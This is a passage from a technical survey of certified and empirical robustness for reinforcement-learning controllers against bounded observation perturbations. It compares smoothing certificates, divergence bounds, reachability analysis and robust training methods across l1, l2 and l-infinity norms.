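Kumar and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 10,000 episodes per controller, played with noise but without an attacker. Because the probabilities are estimates, the certificates hold with 95% confidence. In their tests, the attacker can alter only the newest observation at each step. They also made the Atari games partly random so that a controller could not win by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

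The smoothed controllers' certified mean return was higher than the mean return of ordinary controllers under an actual attack of the same size, both on pole balancing and on a version of Pong that ended after the first point, typically after around 100 steps. The attack used its perturbation budget only on steps where a wrong action would greatly lower the estimated return. A better attack of the same size might lower the ordinary controllers' return further, while the certified return is already a lower bound for the smoothed controllers. The smoothed controllers were therefore more robust in the worst case, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

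An ordinary pole-balancing controller was also much easier to attack when it received the last five observations rather than only the latest. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the larger input, 20 numbers instead of 4, made the network more complex and so more vulnerable.

Attacks on the smoothed controllers did much less damage than the certificates allow. Either the certificates are loose for these tasks or the attacks were weak. A smoothed controller is hard to attack because it acts on a single random draw, so even if an attacker makes a wrong action look best on average, the controller may still choose the right one at that step.

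The method also works with continuous actions, because it certifies the outcome of the episode even if the attack changes the actions. Kumar and colleagues used it on a task in which the controller chooses an acceleration to drive an underpowered car up a hill.

The certificates failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The proof has to allow for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but in Pong a lost point hardly affects the next one, so the attacker has to attack each round separately. If disrupting one round takes an l2 budget of $b$, disrupting 21 rounds takes $b\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6b$, while the noise that the controller can tolerate stays the same. With noise $\sigma = b$ and a total budget $B = 4.6b$, an outcome that has a 90% chance without an attack is guaranteed only about a 0.05% chance under attack.

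### Bounding the mean through divergences

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the mean return without going through separate thresholds. They measure how far an attack can move the probability distribution over whole episodes, using an f-divergence:

$$D_f(q \,\|\, p) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dq}{dp}\right) dp.$$

Here $p$ is the distribution without an attack, $q$ is the distribution under attack, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. Different choices of $f$ give different divergences, including the total variation distance.

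The method first finds a divergence limit that no attack within the budget can exceed. It then looks for the lowest mean return among all distributions within this limit, whether or not any attack could produce them. This makes the bound lower than necessary, but turns a search over all possible attacks into a convex optimisation problem with only two variables. Mu and colleagues chose the two variables using 1,000 episodes and then computed the bound from 10,000 others, at a confidence level of 99%.

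For l2 budgets, they report higher certified returns than policy smoothing, most clearly on Freeway at larger budgets. The advantage shrank as they added more noise. They also argue that, in theory, their bound is at least as tight as that of policy smoothing.

With exact probabilities, though, the ReCePS bound can't be tighter than Kumar and colleagues'. Suppose the return in a one-step task falls steadily as the first noisy reading rises. An attacker who raises that reading by $B$ lowers the probability of exceeding each threshold to exactly the value in Kumar and colleagues' formula, so the mean return equals their bound. A task of this kind can produce any distribution of returns without an attack. Because ReCePS uses only those returns, its bound must also hold for the matching task, so it can't be higher than Kumar and colleagues'. The reported improvement must come from how the two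 methods handle thresholds and sampling error, not from the divergence.

### Does Gaussian noise give an l1 guarantee of its own?

Mu and colleagues also certify returns under an episode l1 budget, for which they use the total variation distance between the noise distributions with and without the perturbation. For a budget of $\epsilon$, their paper prints this distance as

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2} - 1\right).$$

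The printed formula can't be right. It gives a distance of 0.32 with no perturbation, when the distance should be zero, and it approaches 2 for large budgets, although a total variation distance is never more than 1.

The standard formula for two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and centres $\delta$ apart is

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) includes a proof. The two densities are equal on the plane halfway between the centres. Each distribution has probability $\Phi(\|\delta\|_2 / 2\sigma)$ on its own side of the plane, and subtracting the other distribution's probability there gives the distance. For $\sigma = \epsilon = 0.2$, the correct distance is at most 0.38, but the printed formula gives 1.87. The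 published l1 results are reliable only if the code uses the correct formula.

The correct formula contains the l2 norm even though the budget is in l1, because Li and colleagues get their l1 bound from the inequality $\|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1$, which holds for every vector. An l1 certificate derived this way is an l2 certificate at the same radius.

With Gaussian noise, the guarantee for an l1 budget is no stronger than for an l2 budget of the same size. An l1 attacker can put the whole budget on one number, and the perturbation then has the same length in both norms. This is also the worst case in the proof of policy smoothing, so the guaranteed success rate of 0.61 also holds for an l1 budget of 0.2. A bound based on the total variation distance is weaker, because it limits the fall in success rate only to 0.38, from 0.9 to 0.52.

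If the controller instead adds uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ to each number in the observation, the total variation distance is at most $\|\delta\|_1 / (2\lambda)$, so the bound depends on the l1 norm of the perturbation. The benefit over Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ is modest. For a controller that succeeds at a rate of 0.9 without an attack, and an l1 budget of $2\sigma$, uniform noise guarantees a success rate of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for Gaussian noise.

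Both ReCePS and the method of Li and colleagues set their divergence limits as if the attacker perturbed only the first observation. That assumption alone would exclude most of the attacks that matter, but the correct limit also covers attacks spread over many steps because of the theorem behind policy smoothing. The theorem limits how much an adaptive attack can change the probability of any event in the episode, and the largest change it allows is exactly the total variation distance for a shift of $B$.

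### When the mean hides rare failures

A controller can have a good mean return and still fail badly in a few episodes. Li and colleagues therefore certify the exponential utility of the return $R$,

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where a negative $\beta$ penalises variation. For $\beta$ close to zero, the utility is approximately the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Suppose one controller always earns 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $\beta = -0.6$, the first has a utility of 0.5 and the second a utility of 0.43.

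The certification method is the one in ReCePS, with $e^{\beta R}$ in place of the return. Li and colleagues tested it under l1 and l2 budgets on pole balancing, a simulated spacecraft landing and a machine maintenance problem. They trained controllers with different values of $\beta$ and certified each controller at several other values.

Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, even those on the ordinary mean, and especially at large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered them again. On the landing task, the bounds rose as $\beta$ in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

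The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine wears out on a scale from 0 to 10, and the controller can repair it at any time for a cost of 2. If wear reaches 9, a repair is compulsory and costs 5. The best controller repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse controller uses a lower threshold. A false reading from a badly worn machine is then less likely to fall below the threshold and delay the repair. If the threshold is too low, the controller wastes money on early repairs.

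### Per-step l2 budgets

Wu and colleagues, who certify single decisions by averaging over random noise, also give three bounds on the return. They limit the perturbation at each step to an l2 norm of $\epsilon$, so the whole perturbation over $H$ steps has an l2 norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. This value replaces $B$ in the first two bounds.

The first bound concerns the mean return. Smoothing makes the mean a Lipschitz function of the perturbation, and Wu and colleagues subtract the largest possible change:

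$$\text{mean without attack} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,(J_{\max} - J_{\min})\,\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}.$$

$J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. This bound is loose because it uses only the mean return and the range of possible returns. The following table compares it with the other bounds for a task that the controller completes 90% of the time without an attack. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the columns give the l2 norm of the whole perturbation.

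| Bound | $0.5\sigma$ | $\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Policy smoothing | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The second bound concerns percentiles and uses the same formula as policy smoothing. If $\epsilon\sqrt{H} = \sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack, since $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$. Wu and colleagues found this bound much tighter than the first. Mu and colleagues say this analysis covers only attackers who don't adapt, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile formula for attackers who do.

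The third bound avoids the factor $\sqrt{H}$ by following every course the episode could take. At each step, the method computes which actions an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ might cause, runs the game forward for each, and repeats this in every new state. The bound is the lowest return on any branch. The method then raises $\epsilon$ to the next value at which another action becomes possible and adds the new branches. Merging repeated states and cutting branches that can't affect the bound save some computation.

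This search needs a deterministic environment in which the defender can try every branch. It worked well on Freeway, where the certified return equalled the return under an actual attack over a wide range of budgets. On Pong, it gave non-zero guarantees only for small amounts of noise and small budgets. Some controllers that did equally well under attack had very different certified returns.

### Why smoothing is weak against l-infinity attacks

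Gaussian smoothing gives guarantees for l2 balls, so covering an l-infinity attacker requires an l2 ball that contains the l-infinity ball. For a single observation with $d$ inputs, the l2 radius must be $\sqrt{d}$ times the l-infinity radius. For an episode of $H$ steps, the factor is $\sqrt{dH}$, because the perturbation has $dH$ dimensions.

A round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, and each step adds a frame of 7,056 pixels, for a total of 705,600 pixel values. The square root of that is 840, so an l-infinity budget of one grey level (1/255) per step requires an l2 budget of 840/255, or about 3.3, for the episode. Guaranteeing that a 90% success rate stays above 61% under attack then takes noise with a standard deviation of about 3.3, which is more than three times the full brightness range and would hide the game from any controller. The noise has to be so much larger than the attack because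 independent noise, unlike the attack, partly cancels when added up over pixels and steps.

At $\sigma = 0.03$, the highest noise level that suited Wu and colleagues' Pong controllers, the same guarantee covers an l-infinity attack of less than 0.01 grey levels per pixel. For a controller that tolerated ten times as much noise, it would cover only about 0.09 grey levels, while the best per-step certificates on Pong cover one.

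Having few sensors helps only in short episodes. Pole balancing with 4 sensors and 200 steps has a factor of 28, which is small enough to allow useful guarantees. A controller with the same four sensors that runs for an hour at 50 steps per second receives 720,000 numbers, slightly more than in one round of Pong.

### Following the set of possible states

Reachability analysis works directly with a per-step l-infinity budget. It keeps track of every state that the system could be in, as follows:

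1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. Add every allowed perturbation to get the set of possible observations.
3. Pass this set through the network to enclose all possible actions.
4. Apply the equations of motion to get the set of possible next states, then repeat.

If none of the reachable sets touches an obstacle, no attack within the budget can cause a collision. This holds even for attackers who adapt, because the sets include every state their choices could lead to.

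Suppose a system has one number $s$ as its state, and the controller tries to bring it to zero by moving it half of the way at each step. The attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.1:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - 0.5\,(s_t + \delta_t) = 0.5\,s_t - 0.5\,\delta_t.$$

If $s$ starts between −1 and 1, it lies within 0.55 of zero after one step and within 0.325 after two, and the bound approaches 0.1 as the episode continues. The guarantee holds for episodes of any length. Gaussian smoothing would need a larger episode budget with every extra step, because it doesn't account for how the controller corrects earlier errors.

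To obtain this result, the method must track how the action depends on the state. If it stores only a separate range for each, it has to allow for a state of 1 together with an action of +0.55, although the controller would never push in that direction from that state. The state's range then grows to 1.55 after one step and 2.375 after two.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of direction vectors, and contains every point you can get by multiplying each vector by a number between -1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. An l-infinity ball is a zonotope with one direction per input. The sets of states and actions can share directions, which preserves much of the dependence between them. The method has to enlarge the set slightly to account for the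 non-linear parts of the network.

The sets also give a lower bound on the return. If the reward is $-w \cdot |s_t - s^*|$, a weighted distance from a goal $s^*$, the bound is

$$-\sum_t \gamma^t \max_{s \in S_t} \; w \cdot |s - s^*|,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of possible states at step $t$. The true worst-case return may be higher, because no single episode has to pass through the worst state in every set.

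Wendl and colleagues also use the sets in training. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network on one perturbed observation at a time. Their method passes the whole ball of possible observations through the network and penalises the size of the resulting set of actions. One version also penalises the range of the critic's estimates, but it takes roughly three to five times as long to train as ordinary methods. The simpler version takes less than twice as long.

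They tested small networks, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, on tasks such as navigating around an obstacle and controlling a simulated quadrotor. Set-based training produced controllers that they could verify at perturbation budgets up to nine times as large as with the other training methods. These controllers were also quicker to verify. The times in seconds for the navigation task, using four verification programs, were:

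| Program | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 20.7 |
| JuliaReach | no result | 4.5 |
| NNV | no result | 1,903 |

The other three programs don't rely on zonotopes, so the benefit isn't limited to the program used in training. The training has a drawback when perturbations are small or absent. The simpler version made one quadrotor controller more cautious, so the quadrotor took longer to reach its goal.

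Controllers trained against specific attacks withstood those attacks better than ordinary controllers, but their verified returns were no higher. Wendl and colleagues conclude that such training improves robustness only to the attack it uses. The evidence does not establish this, since a low verified return can also mean that the sets grew too large. The same ambiguity arises with DQNs that keep their scores under attack but have no certified actions.

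The main obstacle to wider use of reachability analysis is that it needs a model of the dynamics, with limits on any uncertainty in the equations that determine the next state, whereas policy smoothing only has to run episodes. If the real system differs from the model by more than those limits, the guarantee doesn't apply. Current reachability programs also can't handle the simulator used for Hopper and similar robots, so Wendl and colleagues could test their Hopper controllers only with random noise and the maximal action difference attack. They give no verified return for that robot.

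### Proofs against every attack and estimates of a failure rate

Some evaluations report high-confidence bounds that don't cover the worst perturbation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller that the buyer can run but can't inspect. It adds noise from a chosen distribution to the controller's observations and actions, runs 10,000 episodes, and counts the failures. An episode fails if the controller doesn't complete the task or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, then gives an upper bound on the true failure rate under that noise.

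Policy smoothing also relies on 10,000 random episodes, but runs them without an attack to measure how the smoothed controller normally performs. A theorem then extends the result to every attack within the budget. CORE-RL instead samples episodes under the disturbance, and its bound applies only to disturbances drawn in the same way.

GS and colleagues accept a controller if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, with 90% confidence over all the noise settings in a group. In a simulated driving task, one controller failed in 4.60% of episodes without noise and was rejected because the upper bound was 5.10%. With some noise added to its actions, it failed in 4.44% of episodes and passed with an upper bound of 4.93%. The controller's failure rate was so close to the limit that sampling variation could decide the result, and the noise probably didn't make it safer.

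Their bounds on the reward are much less informative. The same controller earned a mean reward of 23.35 without noise, but the lower bound was −276.64. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin grows with the range of possible rewards. A margin of 300 after 10,000 episodes implies an assumed range of about 20,000.

CORE-RL also includes tests with "adversarial" l-infinity noise, and these show why a statistical bound can't replace a worst-case proof. Another controller for the driving task failed in 20% of episodes without noise. It failed in 65% under uniform random noise of up to 0.05 on its observations, but in only 20% under the adversarial noise, which was limited to 0.06. If both limits use the same scale, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 could have used the same random noise, so the true worst-case failure rate was at least about 65%.

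## Does training against one kind of perturbation protect against others?

A certificate covers only the norm and budget used to compute it. Training could also protect against other kinds of perturbation, because a controller that learns to ignore one kind of false reading might ignore others. How far the protection extends depends on what the training changes in the network.

### Training on attacked observations

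Mądry and colleagues made image classifiers more robust by attacking the training images and teaching the network to label them correctly. The equivalent for a controller is to attack its observations during training. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on Hopper, using an l-infinity budget of 0.075. When tested without any attack, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 3,168, compared with 174 for a controller attacked on half of its training steps and 6 for one attacked on every step.

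The resulting controllers weren't robust either. During training, the attacker looked for the false state with the lowest estimated value. Under this attack, the ordinary controller still earned 1,799, while the controller trained against the attack at every step earned 4. So training failed to find a controller that copes fairly well with it, even though one exists.

Training under attack failed less dramatically with other algorithms. On a balancing task, Zhang and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a single continuous action for each observation. The controller trained under constant attack kept a perfect return of 1,000 without an attack, but the strongest attack cut this to 82, slightly below the 92 of an undefended controller. A DQN trained with half its Pong frames under attack scored 10 without an attack, instead of the usual 21, and lost every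 point under PGD.

Schott and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Unlike an attack on a training image, an attack on a robot also changes what the robot observes next. If the robot falls over, its next observations come from the fall, and a controller under constant attack early in training may see little else. PPO makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected, so when every action ends in a fall, there is hardly any difference in reward to learn from. The controller can also get stuck in a poor region of the task with no way to discover a better one.

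Attacked observations can still help as one part of a training method. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* trains a network that steers four robots across a small grid, and its strongest tests use an l-infinity perturbation budget of 0.20. An ordinary PPO network brought 95.8% of the robots to their goals without an attack and 2.5% under the worst one. A network trained partly on attacked observations brought 96.7% to their goals without an attack and 59.2% under the worst one.

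That method differs from the Hopper experiment in several ways. It computes the attacks on a fixed, already trained network, because when they were computed on the network being trained, that network soon settled on nearly deterministic actions. It also penalises changes in action, but only after an initial period in which the network learns the task. It then keeps the version that does best under attack on a separate set of maps. With these changes combined, the result doesn't show how much the attacked observations contributed.

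### Penalising sensitivity instead

Zhang and colleagues' own solution changes the training objective instead of the observations. The controller collects experience from unperturbed observations, so it keeps its learning signal. For each state it visits, the training algorithm searches the perturbation set for the observation that would change the action most, and adds a penalty for that change. They justified this penalty with their bound on lost return.

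SA-PPO's penalty is half the quantity that the maximal action difference (MAD) attack is designed to increase, summed over the visited states. The algorithm can search for the worst observation with noisy gradient steps or compute an upper bound on the change with linear relaxation. SA-DQN penalises any perturbation that brings another action's score close to or above that of the preferred action. The penalty stops falling once the preferred action leads by a small fixed amount under the worst perturbation.

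RADIAL also takes into account how much a wrong action would cost. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use interval bounds to find the range of estimated returns that each action could have under attack. If the ranges of two actions overlap, an attacker may be able to swap them. For a DQN, the penalty for each alternative $y$ to the chosen action $a$ is

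$$\big(Q(a) - Q(y)\big) \cdot \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a) + \eta\big),$$

where $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are the upper and lower bounds and $\eta$ is half the gap between $Q(a)$ and $Q(y)$. Alternatives with a higher estimate than $a$ carry no penalty.

Suppose that driving on is worth 10 and could appear to be worth as little as 8. Braking is worth 7 and could appear to be worth 9. The overlap is 9 − 8 + 1.5 = 2.5, and multiplying by the gap of 3 between their true values gives a penalty of 7.5. Changing lanes is worth 9.8 and could appear to be worth 11.8. Its overlap is larger, at 3.9, but its penalty is only 0.78, because changing lanes is worth only 0.2 less than driving on.

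For PPO, RADIAL instead uses the bounds to raise the lowest probability that an attacker could force on actions that turned out well, and to lower the highest probability it could force on actions that turned out badly.

### Each norm trains a different kind of smoothness

The norm enters these penalties through the perturbation set. Take a robot with one motor, whose command has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the average command with respect to the observation. If the network is close to linear within the ball, the SA-PPO penalty at one state is

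$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\|w\|_*^2.$$

An l-infinity penalty shrinks the l1 norm of the gradient, an l2 penalty shrinks its l2 norm, and an l1 penalty shrinks its largest absolute entry. For a two-action DQN with margin $m$ and margin gradient $w$, the worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ leaves a margin of about $m - \epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the perturbation norm. Training can reduce the penalty either by making the network smoother in the chosen norm or by widening the margin.

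A penalty against l-infinity perturbations increases with the controller's reliance on any input, so it encourages the network to ignore inputs it doesn't need. A penalty against l1 perturbations depends only on the most influential input, which encourages the network to spread its reliance over many.

A controller might have four sensors that all measure the same lean, and need to change its command by 4 for each unit of lean. It could read one sensor, with gradient $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, or average all four, with gradient $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. Both gradients have an l1 norm of 4, so a penalty against l-infinity perturbations favours neither. A penalty against l2 perturbations favours averaging, because the gradient's l2 norm falls from 4 to 2. A penalty against l1 perturbations does too, because the gradient's largest entry falls from 4 to 1.

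Training against l-infinity attacks could have produced either the averaging controller or the single-sensor controller, but they differ in how well they resist l1 attacks. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 can shift either controller's command by 0.4. With the matched l1 budget of 0.4, an attacker can shift the averaging controller's command by 0.4 and the single-sensor controller's by 1.6.

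### Returns of defended controllers

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SA-PPO did much better than training on attacked observations. On Hopper, SA-PPO with linear relaxation earned 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 3,168 and 734 for ordinary PPO. On Humanoid, SA-PPO with noisy gradient steps earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack, compared with 5,271 and 884 for ordinary PPO. Both tests used an l-infinity budget of 0.075.

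Those tests didn't include attackers that learn to plan ahead. Li and colleagues added two such attackers when they retrained several defences, and reported the median controller from 17 runs. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six attacks, with the l-infinity budget in brackets. "Worst-case training" directly maximises the return against the strongest attacker found during training. Bilevel training is a milder version proposed in the same paper.

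| Method | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
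| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| Bilevel training | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Every defence improved the worst result on every robot, but controllers trained with any defence except worst-case training still lost between about a third and five sixths of their ordinary return. RADIAL-PPO's result on Walker2d is far below what Oikarinen and colleagues originally reported, which was 5,252 without an attack and 4,475 under MAD at a budget of 0.075. However, they trained at a different budget and used MAD as their only attack on robots.

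On Atari games, both SA-DQN and RADIAL did well at 1/255, the l-infinity budget they trained with. The RoadRunner scores in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests separate at larger budgets:

| Controller | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| A3C, undefended | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
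| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

The undefended A3C controller kept 90% of its score at 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its network keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, which hides many small changes. Part of a defended controller's score may therefore come from its network design rather than the defence.

PGD may also overstate the robustness of some of these controllers. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which the controller takes the worst action that the interval bounds can't rule out at each step. At 1/255, SA-DQN scored 0 on RoadRunner, while RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770. Loose bounds may include actions that no perturbation can cause, so SA-DQN's score doesn't prove that a real attack could reduce it to 0.

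### From one budget or norm to another

The RoadRunner scores show that robustness may not extend to a larger budget, even in the same norm. Schott and colleagues found that it may not extend to smaller budgets either. They trained HalfCheetah controllers against l2 attacks of a constant size, and each controller did well at that size but much less well at considerably smaller or larger ones. Controllers trained with a random attack size at each step did well over a wider range.

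Robustness under one norm guarantees some protection under another, because a ball of one norm always contains a smaller ball of the other, but the guaranteed protection is often very small. A controller that withstands every l-infinity perturbation of size 1/255 also withstands every l1 perturbation of size 1/255, but that l1 budget only lets an attacker change one pixel by one grey level. Robustness to l2 attacks on Atari frames guarantees protection against l-infinity perturbations of size 1/255 only if the l2 radius is at least 168 times as large.

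Researchers have studied this question directly in image classifiers. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh used a simple statistical model to prove that robustness to one norm can conflict with robustness to another. The classifiers they trained against several kinds of attack were less robust to each kind than classifiers trained only against that kind. Maini and colleagues then trained with a version of PGD that tries a step in each norm and keeps the most damaging one. Their classifier correctly labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could use any of the three norms, compared with about 41% for earlier methods. The l1 results may be too optimistic, because Croce and Hein later showed that l1 attacks of that period left some of their perturbation budget unused.

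There is little direct evidence for controllers. Zhang and colleagues trained and attacked their controllers under l-infinity, as did Nie and colleagues. RADIAL's formulas work for any lp norm, but its experiments also use l-infinity. Schott and colleagues used l2 for both training and testing. None of these experiments measures how a controller trained against one norm performs under attacks bounded by another.

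The closest result comes from network design. Barbara and colleagues built Pong networks with an l2 Lipschitz bound, and these also resisted l-infinity attacks better than an ordinary network did, though the improvement was smaller than against l2 attacks.

The path-finding study offers weaker evidence. After training against l-infinity attacks, it fine-tuned the network with a term that rewards a larger certified l2 radius under random noise. This raised the share of robots reaching their goals under the worst l-infinity attack from 59.2% to 77.5%, but the average gain over all 21 attack settings was only 2.4 percentage points. The fine-tuning also added more training and rewarded varied actions more strongly, so the l2 term may not account for the whole gain.

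Some defences are likely to fail against perturbations bounded in a different norm because of how they work. The defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) rounds each input to the nearest of a few learned values before passing it to the controller. For Atari games, it used four values per pixel. If these were evenly spaced from black to white, a black pixel would have to change by more than a sixth of the brightness range, or about 43 grey levels, before its rounded value changed, so an l-infinity attack of 5/255 would have no effect on it.

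An l1 attacker could instead concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. With a budget of 28, it could turn 28 black pixels white, and rounding would preserve those changes. Rounding can also make a perturbation larger if the pixel starts near the boundary between two values.

Luu and colleagues tested only l-infinity attacks. Rounding was effective against these at moderate budgets. On Freeway at 5/255, it raised a DQN's score from 0 to 28.1, about the same as RADIAL's 28.5, and combining the two gave 32.4. On Pong at 10/255, however, the DQN with rounding lost almost every point. Rounding has no useful gradient, so PGD had to use an approximation, and a better attack might have done more damage at the smaller budgets.

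### Does robustness cost ordinary performance?

Researchers disagree about whether a robust controller must do worse when nobody attacks it. SA-PPO got a higher reward than ordinary PPO on Humanoid even without an attack, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a smoother controller can be easier to train on a task with many inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that in the game CoinRun, RADIAL-PPO scored 7.1 on the levels it had trained on, compared with 8.3 for ordinary PPO, but both scored about 6.7 on new levels.

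Li and colleagues found that worst-case training reduced the ordinary return by 32% to 72% on the four robots. They argue that this loss comes from how training searches for a controller, and that robustness itself doesn't require it. If no allowed perturbation changes which action is best, some controller is optimal both with and without an attack. Training often fails to find it because a strong attacker sharply lowers the return of most controllers between a poor robust one and a good robust one, so gradient steps stop at the poor one. Even in an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting points led to a poor solution.

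Their remedy, bilevel training, replaces the strongest attacker with one that only tries to change the action probabilities as much as possible, which leaves the controller more ways to improve. This change alone raised the ordinary return by 75% to 156% over worst-case training, and the worst return under attack by 4% to 209%. The version in the table, which also adds ordinary PPO training, came close to PPO's ordinary return on HalfCheetah and Ant and exceeded it on the other two robots.

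These results support the claim that much of the loss in ordinary return comes from the search. But the theory assumes that no perturbation changes the best action, which excludes the hardest cases. When an attacker can hide which way a pole is leaning, robustness may require giving up some ordinary return. The assumption probably holds in most states for small l-infinity budgets on Atari frames, but not for l1 or l2 budgets large enough to move the ball in Pong.

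Schott and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. A reward-preserving attack must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case return and the normal return within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

Here each $Q$ is the return that the best controller for that situation could earn from the current state and action. If the normal return is 10 and the worst-case return is 2, then $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that a return of at least 6.8 remain possible. The attacker can therefore use stronger attacks on open ground than on a narrow bridge.

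The best returns in a complex task are unknown, so a critic estimates them using a slowly updated copy of the controller. From 40 possible perturbation sizes, it finds the largest that should still leave enough return. Training then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit, so that the critic also trains on other sizes.

On HalfCheetah, a controller trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ got a higher return than one trained with random sizes, both without an attack and at every l2 attack size tested. The experiments cover only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and every run started from a controller already trained on the task. They therefore don't show that the method would prevent the collapse on Hopper.

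Another approach keeps training the same and makes the controller choose actions more cautiously. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* studies a controller that tracks every state it could be in, given its past observations and actions, and takes the action with the best worst-case value over those states. CARRL uses a similar rule but does not track past observations and actions.

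The study tested the effect of the cautious rule separately from that of training on attacked observations, using a five-by-five grid with a prize and a bomb. Training on attacked observations with ordinary learning targets protected the controller about as well as standard Q-learning did. Most of the protection came from the cautious rule. Against attackers trained for each controller, the average return was −612 for standard Q-learning and −435 for the fully cautious controller.

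Without an attack, though, the average return fell from 7 to −687. The controller usually couldn't narrow the possible states to fewer than three or four cells, so almost every move near the bomb looked dangerous. About 70% of episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, with a one-point penalty per step. In 268 of 500 training runs, the controller did worse without an attack than against any of 21 trained attackers. The attacker could shift the reported position by a whole cell, which is a lot on such a small grid.

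On pole balancing, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 on the raw readings, the cautious rule did not lower the return without an attack, and both the standard and the cautious controller earned a perfect 500. Under random perturbations, the standard controller's return fell to 291, while the same network with the cautious rule and no further training stayed at 500. With the rule, each decision took 1.14 milliseconds, about 34 times as long as without it, but the task allows 20 milliseconds per step. The rule also requires the equations of motion, and its protection weakened at larger budgets. In a smaller test with attacks on the pole's sensors, the return was 500 at a budget of 0.05 but fell to 140 under the worst attack at 0.10.

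## Do norm balls describe real sensor errors and attacks?

A norm ball describes an attacker with a single number, the radius. Research groups that use the same norm, radius and scaling can compare their results directly, and dual norms give exact formulas for the best linear attack and for many certificates. Nearly every proof about a controller's robustness assumes that the perturbation lies in a norm ball or a box.

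Norm balls also model some real errors reasonably well, such as the bounded measurement errors that Zhang and colleagues consider. If a manufacturer guarantees that each reading is accurate within a stated tolerance, the possible errors fill a box. Dividing each reading by its tolerance turns this box into an l-infinity ball of radius 1. An l1 ball suits a machine on which most sensors work and a few are badly wrong.

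An l2 ball suits independent random noise. When the number of readings $d$ is large, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each reading almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so a ball of slightly larger radius contains nearly every error. But random noise almost never points in the direction of the worst perturbation in that ball.

### The same budget in different units

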